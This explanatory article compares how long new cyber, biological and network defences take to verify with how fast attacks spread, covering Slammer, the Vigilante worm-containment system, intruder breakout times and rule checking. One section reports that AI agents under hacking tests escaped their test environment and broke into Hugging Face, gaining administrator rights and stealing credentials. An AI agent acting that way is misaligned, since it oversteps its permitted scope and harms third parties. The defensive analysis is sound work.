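# How long it takes to verify a new defence, compared with how fast cyber, biological and physical attacks unfold

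## What it means to check a new defence in time

A countermeasure is any action or product for stopping or limiting an attack, an outbreak or a fault. Some countermeasures already exist when the trouble starts, but sometimes engineers have to write a filter against a worm nobody has seen before, or a laboratory has to design a vaccine against a virus that has just begun to spread. Someone must then check whether the new countermeasure works and whether it causes harm. AI systems increasingly write the first draft of such defences, at least in software, so drafting takes less time and checking makes up more of the wait.

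Whether defenders can check a new countermeasure in time depends on the verification latency and the attack window. Verification latency is the time from a finished draft of the countermeasure to having enough evidence to use it. The attack window is the time from the first detectable sign of a threat to the harm the countermeasure is meant to prevent.

### The time budget

A countermeasure prevents the harm only if every step towards it finishes before the window closes:

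*detection + drafting + verification + deployment + time to take effect ≤ attack window*

Detection runs from the first detectable sign to the moment somebody notices it. Deployment brings the countermeasure to the machines or people that need it. The last term is close to zero for a network filter and can be weeks for a vaccine, because the body needs time to build immunity. Verification gets whatever the other four terms leave over. If the window lasts ten hours and the other steps use nine, a one-hour check fits and a two-hour check does not, however good it is. (The plain sum assumes that the steps follow one another. Where a team can overlap them, say by shipping doses to depots while a trial is still running, only the part that does not overlap counts.)

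The budget comes from time-based security, an idea of the security writer Winn Schwartau. He dates it to 1996 in *Time-Based Security Fundamentals* and published it in a 1998 journal article, *Time-based security explained*. His rule, P > D + R, is that a system is secure if its protection (P) holds an attacker off for longer than the defender needs to detect the attack (D) and react (R). He illustrates it with a jewellery shop. The window glass gives no protection, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second and the police need two minutes, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds. For a company network, he allows ten seconds to detect the intruder, two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem, which gives the intruder nine minutes and ten seconds of free access.

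Those two minutes of fixing apply only to a familiar problem with a known remedy. When the remedy does not exist yet, Schwartau's single reaction time has to be divided into drafting, verification, deployment and taking effect, and a delay in any one of them can make the total too long. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a non-technical failure. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked his own aircraft, told ground control about it, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The hijacking was detected almost immediately, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before eight.

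In computer security, the problem is more often slow detection. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security incidents for real timings and found 1,795 cases of hacking or malicious software. Only 150 had an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only five had an exact time for how long the thieves took to extract the data, and in the four that allow a comparison, they finished before the victim noticed. Farhang and Grossklags call the available data insufficient, and five cases prove little. Still, checking a new defence faster does not help a defender who takes half a year to notice an intruder.

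### Three ways of checking

A formal check is a computation that proves a stated property holds in every case the model covers. *seL4*, an article about the verification of an operating-system kernel of that name, gives a small example of how this differs from ordinary testing. A program divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and one with 8 and 16, run every line and every branch, and both pass. The program still fails on 0 and −1, because the larger number is zero. A proof has to deal with that case, since it covers all possible inputs.

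A formal proof shows that a countermeasure meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must and must not do. The proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out, and it is also limited by its underlying model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these limits for the kernel: the proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and the proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing.

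How long a formal check takes depends on how much of the work people have already done. Writing a proof from scratch takes human ingenuity, and the seL4 team reports significant effort for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, but a machine can check one more change against a fixed property. The best example is computer networks, whose devices forward traffic according to rules. A new rule can send packets round in a loop or into a dead end (a "black hole"). Older tools looked for such faults offline and took seconds to hours, according to an early *VeriFlow* abstract. *VeriFlow*, by Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, cut this to hundreds of microseconds per rule. Their program sits between the network's central controller and its devices. For each new rule, it finds the groups of packets affected, works out the paths they would now take, and searches only those paths. In a simulated network of 172 routers,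 it finished 97.8 per cent of its checks within a millisecond, according to University of Illinois slides. A later tool, *Delta-net*, averages about 40 microseconds.

These speeds apply to narrow checks, such as whether a rule creates loops or black holes. A rule can pass those checks and still divert the wrong customer's traffic. Stopping the attack is a separate property, and someone has to specify it before a machine can check whether a filter has it.

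Simulation means running a model of the system to see what the countermeasure would do in chosen scenarios. It can handle systems too complex for proof, such as epidemics. The study *Evaluation by simulation of clinical trial designs for evaluation of treatment* compared several ways of testing a drug during an outbreak of viral haemorrhagic fever. Across the scenarios, survival without the drug ranged from 35 to 75 per cent, the drug raised or lowered survival by up to 40 percentage points, and in some runs no more patients were available after the first 20, 50 or 100. For the start of an outbreak, the results favoured trials that compare two groups and check the data at intervals so that they can stop early.

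A simulation result applies only to the scenarios its designers thought to include, and only as far as the model resembles the world. Running the simulation may take minutes, but most of the time goes into building the model and comparing it with observations. For a new pathogen or a new kind of attack, those observations may not exist yet, and a faster computer cannot provide them.

In a trial run, people use the countermeasure on a limited part of the real world and measure what happens. Software companies do this routinely. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes applying a change to a subset of the service, evaluating it, and using the result to decide whether to continue the release. In a staged rollout, that subset then grows in steps. A trial run can expose faults that nobody included in a specification or a model, if they appear in that part of the world during the trial. Spotify,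 which sells a tool for such releases, describes a first stage that covers about one per cent of users and lasts from a few hours to a day. That is enough to notice a fivefold rise in crashes, but detecting subtler damage requires a larger share of users.

A vaccine trial has to wait until volunteers have developed immunity and enough of them have been exposed to the virus, and better statistics shorten only part of that wait. In the simulations in *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic*, designs that updated their estimates as results came in needed fewer patients and reached a conclusion sooner on average. Some simulated trials still ended without a decision because there were no new patients left to enrol.

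### Counting delay in doublings

An incoming missile gives its target a countdown, and so, less predictably, does a power failure cascading through a grid. A threat that spreads is different, since each hour of delay costs more than the hour before. Minutes and days are then poor units for comparing threats, and the doubling time, in which the number of infected machines or people doubles, is a better one. A delay costs

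*n = delay ÷ doubling time*

doublings, and over that delay the harm grows by a factor of 2ⁿ.

Suppose a worm's infections double every 10 seconds among 100,000 vulnerable machines, and an epidemic's infections double every 10 days in a large country. Each has infected 100 machines or people when a draft countermeasure is ready. These numbers are invented, though infections by the Slammer worm of 2003 did double within seconds.

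| Time spent on checking | Worm: machines infected | Epidemic: people infected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 200 (1 doubling) | 100 |
| 1 minute | 6,400 (6 doublings) | 100 |
| 5 minutes | all 100,000 | 100 |
| 10 days | all 100,000 | 200 (1 doubling) |
| 30 days | all 100,000 | 800 (3 doublings) |
| 100 days | all 100,000 | 102,400 (10 doublings) |

The worm runs out of machines to infect after about 100 seconds, so a five-minute check, though it would be very fast for a vaccine, would finish too late to protect any of them. In the epidemic, a five-minute delay makes almost no difference, and even a month-long check allows only half as many doublings as a one-minute check allows the worm. Shortening the check by one doubling time halves the harm in both cases, but that means saving ten seconds for the worm and ten days for the epidemic.

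The formula describes the early phase of spread. Growth slows as a worm runs short of targets or as people change their behaviour, so 2ⁿ overstates the harm from a long delay.

### One attack or a whole campaign

Whether a new defence comes too late depends on whom it should protect. The robbers in Schwartau's jewellery shop leave after two minutes, so a lock invented during the robbery won't save the jewels. But if the same gang robs a different shop every week for a year, a lock that takes two months to design and test still protects most of the shops.

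The time budget therefore has to be worked out twice, once for a single attack and once for the whole campaign. The single-attack window closes when a particular victim is harmed. The campaign window stays open as long as a worthwhile share of the victims has yet to be harmed, and in computing it can be very long. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) cites incident data in which break-ins through a known flaw peak long after the patch is released, because so many administrators are slow to install it. But an individual machine with old, unpatched flaws might last only days on the open internet, so the patch could be far too late for that machine and still early for most others.

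When the number of victims doubles at a steady rate, half of all victims so far were hit within the most recent doubling time. A countermeasure that misses the first hundred victims of an epidemic can still arrive in time for nearly everybody, as long as the epidemic has not already reached most of the population.

### The two errors

People can deploy a harmful countermeasure if they stop checking too early, or withhold one that would have worked if they check for too long. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy writes that too little testing of a vaccine may let a useless or harmful product reach the public, while the delay from too much testing may lead to deaths.

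Beattie and colleagues turned the same dilemma into a rule for software patches. An administrator should install a patch as soon as

*chance that the patch is bad × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in without it × cost of the break-in*

The chance of a bad patch falls with time as other people install it and report problems, while the chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn of the flaw. If installing the patch costs almost nothing and a break-in costs *C* times as much as a bad patch, the rule simplifies to installing when the chance of a bad patch is at most *C* times the chance of a break-in.

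Of the 136 catalogued flaws from 1999 to 2001 in their data, 112 had a patch, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of these patches, or 18 per cent. Half of the 20 warnings that a patch was faulty took more than 17 days to appear, and one took 500. Suppose that a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch and has a 2 per cent chance of happening. Under the rule, the administrator should then accept up to a 20 per cent chance that a patch is bad, and so should install an average patch from this sample, at 18 per cent, on the first day. If the two mishaps cost the same, the limit drops to 2 per cent and waiting makes sense. How much checking is enough therefore depends on the relative cost of the two errors, even for the same patch.

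The rule is approximate. Beattie and colleagues treat total loss as lowest when the risk of a break-in equals the risk from the patch. But it is lowest when one more day of waiting increases the first risk by as much as it reduces the second, which can happen on a different day. Waiting also works as a check only if others install the patch first, and Beattie and colleagues concede in a footnote that their advice would lose much of its effect if everyone followed it.

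In medicine, the standard of proof sets the balance between the errors. FDA's *A Flexible Clinical Trial Design Suitable for Emerging Disease Outbreaks* defines a type I error as concluding that a treatment is superior when it is not, and warns that changing a trial along the way can make this error more likely. Guarding against it strictly takes more patients and therefore more time. The economist Andrew Lo and colleagues argue, according to the MIT centre's summary of their work, that regulators should vary the approval standard with the properties of the disease. The argument is strong for a deadly, fast-growing epidemic but weaker for a vaccine that millions of healthy people would take, because a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit.

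### Buying time and checking beforehand

Defenders can also gain time by slowing the threat. A holding measure is an action approved in advance, usually reversible, that slows a threat while something better is prepared, such as disconnecting a server or closing schools. Because people can undo it, a mistake does less harm and a lighter check is enough. If a measure stretched the invented worm's doubling time from 10 seconds to 40, infections would double one and a half times during a one-minute check instead of six, leaving about 280 infected machines instead of 6,400. Beattie and colleagues mention administrators who shut off a vulnerable service as a last resort, but are unimpressed because a site that can do without the service probably should not be running it. Holding measures cause the most disruption where people depend most on the system, so somebody has to weigh that disruption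 before the emergency.

A pre-verified response goes further, because people design and check it before a crisis and only have to trigger it during the crisis. Schwartau recommended something close to this when he urged administrators to get management to agree beforehand that detected condition A calls for reaction B. He had seen companies come to a near standstill under attack because they had no such policy. The trigger is the weak point, because a person or program has to recognise condition A within seconds or hours, and the earlier check does not cover a threat that only resembles A.

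When researchers can't prepare a countermeasure in advance, they may still be able to prepare a way to test it. After the West African Ebola outbreak, *Offering patients more* called for off-the-shelf designs for drug trials that researchers have already tried out in practice by the time the first cases appear.

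## Internet worms: Slammer and the Vigilante system

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open or install it. Slammer, the fastest worm researchers had seen, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw called a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. SQL Server copied part of an incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fitted. A message that was too long could overwrite the return address, which determines what code the program runs next, and give whoever wrote the message control of the machine.

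Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), which reconstructed the outbreak from the worm's traffic. An earlier report by the same researchers, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one, during the first minute. Infections by the Code Red worm, which reached about 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes.

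Code Red and Slammer both picked their targets at random, but Code Red had to open a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for answers. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet line allowed, which early in the outbreak was about 4,000 a second on average. After roughly three minutes, the infected machines together were sending more than 55 million packets a second, and the worm's growth slowed because parts of the network had no capacity left.

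The researchers estimated these figures by counting the packets that Slammer sent to small, mostly unused ranges of internet addresses and scaling up. According to a sidebar to the printed article, they could effectively see one address in 16,384, which was enough to follow the spread but not to find the first infected machine. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treat this as a minimum, because a mistake in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored ranges.

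The doubling time is also a little rough. It comes from an estimate that each infected machine infected seven others a minute, or one about every 8.5 seconds. But new victims start infecting others straight away, so the total doubles in about 5.9 seconds with continuous growth at that rate, though either figure left people almost no time to respond.

### Why people could not respond in time

At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes 65,536 after 16 doublings, or two minutes and 16 seconds. Real growth slowed towards the end as the worm congested the network, but not by enough to help defenders. Notifying someone and getting them to a keyboard, which Schwartau put at seven minutes, would have used up most of the time available to respond.

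Network operators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking all packets addressed to port 1434, the numbered entry point that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

The filter was very easy to draft and check because Slammer's packets were easy to recognise, existing equipment could block them, and hardly any important traffic used the same port. If the worm had come in through the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm. Verifying the filter took little effort, but defenders still acted too late because people had to detect the worm and deploy the filter.

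They also had a tested remedy long before the attack. A security researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the public learned of it. Slammer infected only machines whose owners had not installed the patch.

The worm carried no destructive instructions, but the volume of its packets caused network failures that contributed to flight cancellations and disrupted cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. A filter that arrived an hour later would have been too late to help nearly all the victims of such a version.

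### How Vigilante produced a defence

Researchers concluded that the response had to be automatic. By 2004, several teams had written programs that drafted filters from network traffic. One of them, Honeycomb, compared the connections arriving at honeypots, which are decoy machines that no legitimate user has a reason to contact, and turned the longest run of bytes that two connections shared into a filter. These programs drafted filters quickly but did not verify that the filters were correct. An attacker could get ordinary traffic blocked by sending text that appeared in it to a honeypot.

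In *Vigilante* (2005), Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues argued that nobody would deploy automatic containment unless it almost never blocked legitimate traffic. Their system, developed at the University of Cambridge and Microsoft Research, therefore ran on the same machines as the vulnerable program, where software can observe what a message does.

The process starts at a detector, a machine that runs a monitored copy of a program such as SQL Server. The monitoring software marks every byte that arrives from the network as "dirty" and keeps the mark when the program copies the byte. It raises an alarm if the program is about to run dirty data as code, jump to an address made of dirty data, or pass dirty data to a sensitive function, such as one that starts other programs. The software doesn't need a description of the flaw being attacked, so it can catch attacks on unknown flaws.

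In the tests reported in Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2008), the journal version of *Vigilante*, this monitoring caught all three real worms and all 18 artificial attacks. The best of the older tools tried on the same 18 had caught half. The monitoring also made programs respond 38 to 51 times more slowly. That is too slow for a company's main database, but it is acceptable on a honeypot, which serves no customers, and a few detectors can serve everyone else.

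When a detector catches an attack, it writes a self-certifying alert. The alert lists the vulnerable program, the kind of control the attacker can gain, the attack messages, and the position of the crucial bytes in them. For Slammer, the alert was 457 bytes long. It identified the version of SQL Server and gave position 97 in the message as the place for the address the program would jump to.

The detector sends the alert to its neighbours in a dedicated network, and they pass it on. Each machine that receives the alert checks it by replaying the attack in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. The virtual machine holds a copy of the program with an added harmless function called Verified. Before the replay, the checking software replaces the attacker's address at position 97 with the address of Verified. If Verified runs, a message from outside has taken control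 of the program. If Verified does not run within a set time, the machine discards the alert. Either way, it throws the virtual machine away and starts a fresh one for the next check.

A machine that has confirmed an alert pauses the vulnerable program and writes its own filter. It replays the attack and records every decision in the program that depends on the content of the message. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a few lines of code that add 16 to the first byte of a message and continue only if the result is 49. The code then copies the following bytes into memory until it reaches a zero. A successful attack must therefore begin with the byte 33, and none of the bytes after it may be zero until they have overwritten the return address. The machine installs these conditions as a filter in front of the program, which resumes without a restart.

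The pause protects the machine as soon as the check succeeds, and it only has to last until the filter is written.

### Why a machine can trust a stranger's alert

A computer that receives a Vigilante alert does not need to trust the sender, which may be mistaken or may be the attacker, because it can test the alert's claim that a particular message takes control of a particular program. Verified runs only if the claim is true. The receiver runs the test on its own copy of the program with its own settings, so it also learns whether its own machine is at risk.

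The replay also filters out detectors' mistakes. A detector may raise a false alarm when a program uses a number from a message to look up an address in a table, even though the program has already checked that the number is within bounds. An alert based on this mistake fails the replay, so the detector doesn't send it.

The check is fast because one successful attack proves that a flaw exists. Proving that a program has no such flaw would mean covering every possible message, as a formal check does. The check also applies the same rule to every attack and every program: a message from the network must not decide what code runs or what a sensitive function does. Costa and colleagues wrote this rule in advance, so nobody has to work out during an outbreak what counts as harm.

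Each machine generates its own filter, using a method the researchers had analysed and tested beforehand. Vigilante relies on that method instead of testing the finished filter, so only the alert needs checking during the attack.

### Milliseconds against doublings

Costa and colleagues measured each step on ordinary workstations of the time, using Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows itself. Each figure is the average of five runs.

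| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector generates the alert | 18 ms | 206 ms | 2,667 ms |
| One machine verifies the alert | 10 ms | 18 ms | 75 ms |
| From the attack on a detector to a verified alert on a vulnerable machine, through three relays | 79 ms | 305 ms | 3,044 ms |
| Vulnerable machine generates the filter | 24 ms | 273 ms | 3,402 ms |
| Vulnerable machine installs the filter | under 0.4 ms | under 0.4 ms | under 0.4 ms |

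Verifying the Slammer alert took 10 milliseconds, or about 0.0012 of the worm's doubling time. In those 10 milliseconds, the number of infected machines grows by less than 0.1%. The whole sequence, from the attack on the detector to a working filter, took about 103 milliseconds, or 0.012 doubling times. The sequence took more than six seconds for Code Red, but that worm doubled only every 37 minutes, so this was about 0.003 doubling times, a quarter of the figure for Slammer.

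The five computers in this test were connected in a chain on a local network. For the internet as a whole, Costa and colleagues simulated 500,000 machines, of which 75,000 were vulnerable to Slammer, and started the worm on ten of them. If one in a thousand of the vulnerable machines was a detector, the worm infected less than 5 per cent of the vulnerable machines. The result held even when infected machines flooded their neighbours with fake alerts.

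By a rough calculation, detection takes far longer than verification, so more detectors would save more machines than a faster check. One in a thousand of 75,000 machines is 75 detectors, and a worm that picks its victims at random will hit about a thousand susceptible machines before it reaches the first detector. Growing from ten infections to a thousand takes between six and seven doublings, or nearly a minute at Slammer's reported speed. In the simulation, the alert then took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all vulnerable machines. That is 0.3 doublings, during which the number of infected machines grows by roughly a quarter.

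A slower check would still delay alerts significantly, because every relay verifies an alert before passing it on. With about five steps between a detector and a vulnerable machine, a one-second check adds about five seconds, which is more than half the time the worm takes to double. In the simulations, Vigilante was noticeably less effective with a check that slow. It was also less effective when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer or started from 10,000 machines, which is already 13 per cent of the vulnerable population.

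The simulated worm searched for targets at random, as Slammer did. Costa and colleagues left flash worms, a theoretical type that would spread even faster, for later study. An attacker who knew where the detectors were could avoid them, so they wanted many detectors in many places.

### What the guarantees leave out

The three kinds of alert cover attacks in which a message redirects a program, inserts code into it or changes the values it passes to a sensitive function. Worms commonly spread in these ways. But logging in with a stolen password or opening an infected attachment doesn't make the program break any rule, so a replay can't demonstrate an attack.

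The replay can also reject a real attack of the right kind. Some programs convert the crucial bytes before using them, for instance from text into a number, and then the checking software can't simply insert the address of Verified. Other attacks succeed only if the program runs its parallel tasks in a particular order, though Costa and colleagues knew of no earlier worm that depended on this. These failures can make a machine reject a genuine warning, but they don't make it act on a false one.

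The claim that filters never block innocent messages also needs qualifying. Costa and colleagues show that any message matching the exact filter could take over the program if the program were in the same state as during the replay and ran its tasks in the same order. In another state, the same message might do nothing, but the filter would still drop it. They count such a message as an attack, which is reasonable for Slammer because a normal client has no reason to send one.

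An exact filter can be too narrow, because it blocks only messages that have every feature of the attack the machine detected. The first Slammer filter would have let through a variant with a shorter message. Vigilante therefore puts a broader filter in front of the exact one. The machine passes a message that doesn't match the broad filter straight to the program, and drops one that matches both filters. If a message matches only the broad filter, the machine sends it to the slow monitoring software for a decision. This keeps mistakes rare without slowing normal traffic much. With filters installed and ten attack messages arriving each second, the extra load on the processor was 0.2 per cent for SQL Server and about 2 per cent for the web server that Code Red attacked.

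The broad filter for Slammer caught every variant that used the same flaw, but the filters for Blaster and Code Red did not. Blaster's author could have evaded detection by the filter by moving a particular string within the message, and Code Red's author could have done so by putting a plus sign among the filler characters. At that stage, an attacker could also get past any of the filters by splitting a message across several packets. Each new variant that evaded a filter would have to reach a detector before the machines could block it.

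### Attacks on the alert network

Attackers can also target a system that reacts automatically to messages from untrusted machines. The simplest attack is to send so many fake alerts that machines have no time to check the real one. In Vigilante, a machine forwards only alerts it has verified, so a fake gets no further than the attacker's direct neighbours. Each machine also ignores duplicates and limits how many alerts it checks from each neighbour.

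These limits would be useless if an attacker could pose as thousands of neighbours, so every participant needs a certificate from a central authority, which also assigns the participant's place in the network. The system therefore relies on this authority to keep one attacker from posing as many participants, even though machines don't have to trust what other participants claim.

The alerts are themselves dangerous because each contains a working attack. *Exploit hijacking* (Raiciu, Handley and Rosenblum, 2006) examined how someone could use one to build a new worm. Costa and colleagues reply that the damage would be limited, since the new worm would have to compete with one already spreading. That is a good answer for an outbreak like Slammer, but a much weaker one if a detector catches an intruder who was quietly using an unknown flaw against a few chosen victims, because the alert would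 then give the method to everyone on the network.

### Why it stayed a prototype

Microsoft's researchers showed Vigilante at the company's TechFest event, where eWeek described it as a prototype. Its measured speed was adequate, but the design did not become general practice, probably because it protects people only once many of them have joined. Someone has to run the detectors, relays and certificate authority, and every protected machine needs a virtual copy of its programs with exactly the same settings as the real ones. Companies would have had to pay for all this in advance to guard against rare outbreaks, and to let a message from outside pause their servers.

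Protections on each machine probably also reduced the need for systems like Vigilante. One such protection prevents the processor from running the contents of certain memory as code, which stops attacks that insert code. Costa and colleagues used it as a second, much faster detector, and noted that new hardware was reducing its overhead to almost nothing. Another protection places programs at random positions in memory, which makes it harder for attackers to redirect them. Both have gaps, but they work without an alert or anyone else's participation.

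Vigilante's detection method saw the clearest later use. By 2006, according to Costa and colleagues, other researchers had built two systems that tracked dirty data in the same way. One, Argos, extended the tracking from single programs to a complete operating system. The other reduced the slowdown by letting the processor run at full speed whenever it was not handling data from the network. Engineers can also use the replay without an alert network, by running a known exploit against a patched program to test whether the patch stops it.

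## Blocking an intruder inside a network

Vigilante's replay does not help against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. The intruder's actions may look like an administrator's ordinary work, and the countermeasures (cutting off a machine, closing a route, withdrawing an account's rights) also affect legitimate administrators.

### How long intruders take

Security firms publish several timings for intrusions, and each starts or stops at a different event. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company describes the average as a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the intruder began stealing data within four minutes of first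 access.

Breakout time is a fair estimate of the attack window if the countermeasure is to isolate the first machine. Once the intruder has reached another machine, isolating the first no longer removes them, and defenders have to find out where else they have been. The harm may come before breakout, if the first machine holds valuable data, or long after it.

Some criminals divide an attack between two groups. The first gets in, often through malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and the second carries out the extortion. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the median hand-off time, from the first group's access to the second's, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

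Defenders may have much longer than 22 seconds before anyone encrypts their files, because the second group can act whenever it likes after the hand-off. The hand-off is fast because the first group now often works directly with the second and installs that group's malware during the initial infection. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, and finding a buyer took time. Defenders have therefore lost the hours in which an infected machine was still a minor problem. Mandiant advises them to remove the infection before the second group starts working by hand, and to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a larger attack.

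Dwell time, the detection term in the time budget, runs from the start of an intrusion to its discovery. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026), reports a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers inside companies, the median was 122 days. The overall median mixes very different cases, because spies try to stay hidden while extortionists eventually have to contact their victims. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers.

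CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell defences, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Their figures also don't show how fast a typical intruder is across all companies, because Mandiant counts only the intrusions it investigated, and an average breakout time can include only intruders who broke out. But even if the true average were two hours, a company that has to wake somebody up, explain the alert and get approval for a block could easily use most of that time.

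### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps without a person approving each one. The agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The daily counts and clock times below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's technical report.

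| Date | Recovered actions | Events (times in UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | First recovered action at 02:28, outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry to production systems; full control of one machine by 19:53; administrator rights over several groups of machines at 22:43 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Movement through the internal network; access to source code |
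| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts access; last action at 14:14 |

The agents took 17,613 actions in total. Their campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Counting back from the last action puts their entry at roughly the early hours or morning of Saturday. They then took most of the day to gain full control of a machine, and less than three more hours to become administrators of several groups of machines. A defender who noticed them at once would have had far longer than CrowdStrike's 29 minutes to contain the intrusion.

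Hugging Face did not notice them at once. Several of its security tools raised alerts, but noze reports that these were not given enough priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first public account, came out on Thursday 16 July and dates the detection to "earlier this week", so staff probably recognised the intrusion on the Monday, the day they cut it off. Like the Swiss Air Force during the Geneva hijacking, the company had a gap in coverage outside working hours. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

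*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Failed attempts leave traces, so defenders had plenty to notice. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* suggests using bursts of failures to trigger a response. Legitimate programs rarely produce hundreds of failed logins on four separate systems within ten minutes, so software can respond to such a burst by temporarily blocking the account or limiting how many requests it can make. The company can lift the restriction if the alarm turns out to be false.

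### Which defences would have fitted

If somebody had recognised the intrusion on Saturday morning, the company could probably by Monday afternoon have drafted and checked most of the new defences it later put in place, though these are much easier to list after reading the technical report.

The quickest defence would have been to quarantine the affected machines. By Saturday evening, the agents were running on eleven machines in one group. A rule that isolates eleven known addresses takes minutes to write, and a computer can check that it isolates them in less than a second, as the timings below show.

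A second candidate is a rule that Hugging Face added only after the incident. It blocks all programs in the company's production system from reaching an internal cloud service that hands out credentials, which the agents had used to extend their access. Writing the rule and proving that it closes the route are easy, but finding out which legitimate programs need the service takes longer. Engineers could search the logs for past requests and try the block on a few machines first, which might take hours or a day. That is too slow for a 29-minute breakout but would have fitted into the weekend of the incident.

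The company could also have reduced the rights of one shared account. Someone had mistakenly given the account far too many rights, so the agents needed only its stolen credential to obtain administrator access to several groups of machines at 22:43 on Saturday. A program can list every account with administrator rights in seconds. Somebody then has to decide which accounts should have those rights, and test that the shared account still does its job with fewer.

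The agents had also stolen credentials, which defenders had to replace. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists mass replacement of credentials among the responses that worked. Replacing only the stolen ones would have been less disruptive, but Hugging Face would first have had to identify them. The agents had encoded their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered once they could decode it. If the company had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, a check that those credentials no longer worked would have passed even though the search had missed the other three quarters.

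Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says they did in hours what would usually take days. Finding a usable model took up some of the time saved. The company first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. It now advises others to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

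Fixing the flaw that let the agents in required a change to Hugging Face's own software. Until a fix was ready, the company could in principle have turned off the vulnerable way of loading datasets, but that would have disrupted the customers who used it.

### How a program checks a blocking rule

A network device holds a table of rules that match packets by features such as the sender's address, the destination and the port. The rules can overlap. One may cover a thousand addresses and another just one of them, and a priority setting decides which rule applies. A person cannot tell what a new rule will do from its text alone, because its effect depends on all the other rules across the network.

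There are far too many possible packets to test one by one, so VeriFlow, the program by Khurshid and colleagues, divides them into classes. Every device in the network treats all packets in a class the same way, so tracing one shows what happens to the rest. When a new rule arrives, the program finds the existing rules that overlap with it and splits the affected traffic into classes wherever one of those rules starts or stops applying. For each class, it maps where the devices would send the packets and follows the paths. If a path returns to a device it has already passed through, the rule creates a loop. If no path leads to a forbidden machine, packets in that class cannot reach it.

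The program can also run checks that operators write, such as whether certain traffic always passes through a firewall. If a rule fails a check, the operator can have the program reject it, or install it and raise an alarm.

In the 2013 tests, the average check took 0.38 milliseconds. Answering the question took only about 0.01 milliseconds of this, and finding the classes and drawing the maps took the rest, so asking several questions takes little longer than asking one. The checks are fast because most changes are small; 94.5 per cent of the updates affected a single class. The slowest check took 159 milliseconds, for a rule that affected 511 classes. At the average speed, the program could check about 70,000 rules one after another in 27 seconds, the fastest breakout time CrowdStrike recorded.

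Blocking rules can be harder to check than the rules in the main test, which matched packets only by destination. A firewall rule may also match the sender and the port, which creates more classes of packets. In a further test that added such rules, checks took between about 0.1 and 1.3 milliseconds on average, depending on the order in which the program looked at these features. Khurshid and colleagues also removed each of the 381 links in use from their simulated network, one at a time, as an engineer might pull a cable to isolate part of a network. Checking the consequences took 1.15 seconds on average and 4.05 seconds at most. For changes on that scale, they suggest installing the rule first and checking it while it is running.

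Newer programs are faster. *VERCEL* (2024) describes one that took 53 microseconds per change on data from Stanford's campus network, about an eighth of VeriFlow's time. Delta-net is even faster, but it is less useful against an intruder because it models only forwarding and cannot check rules that filter packets.

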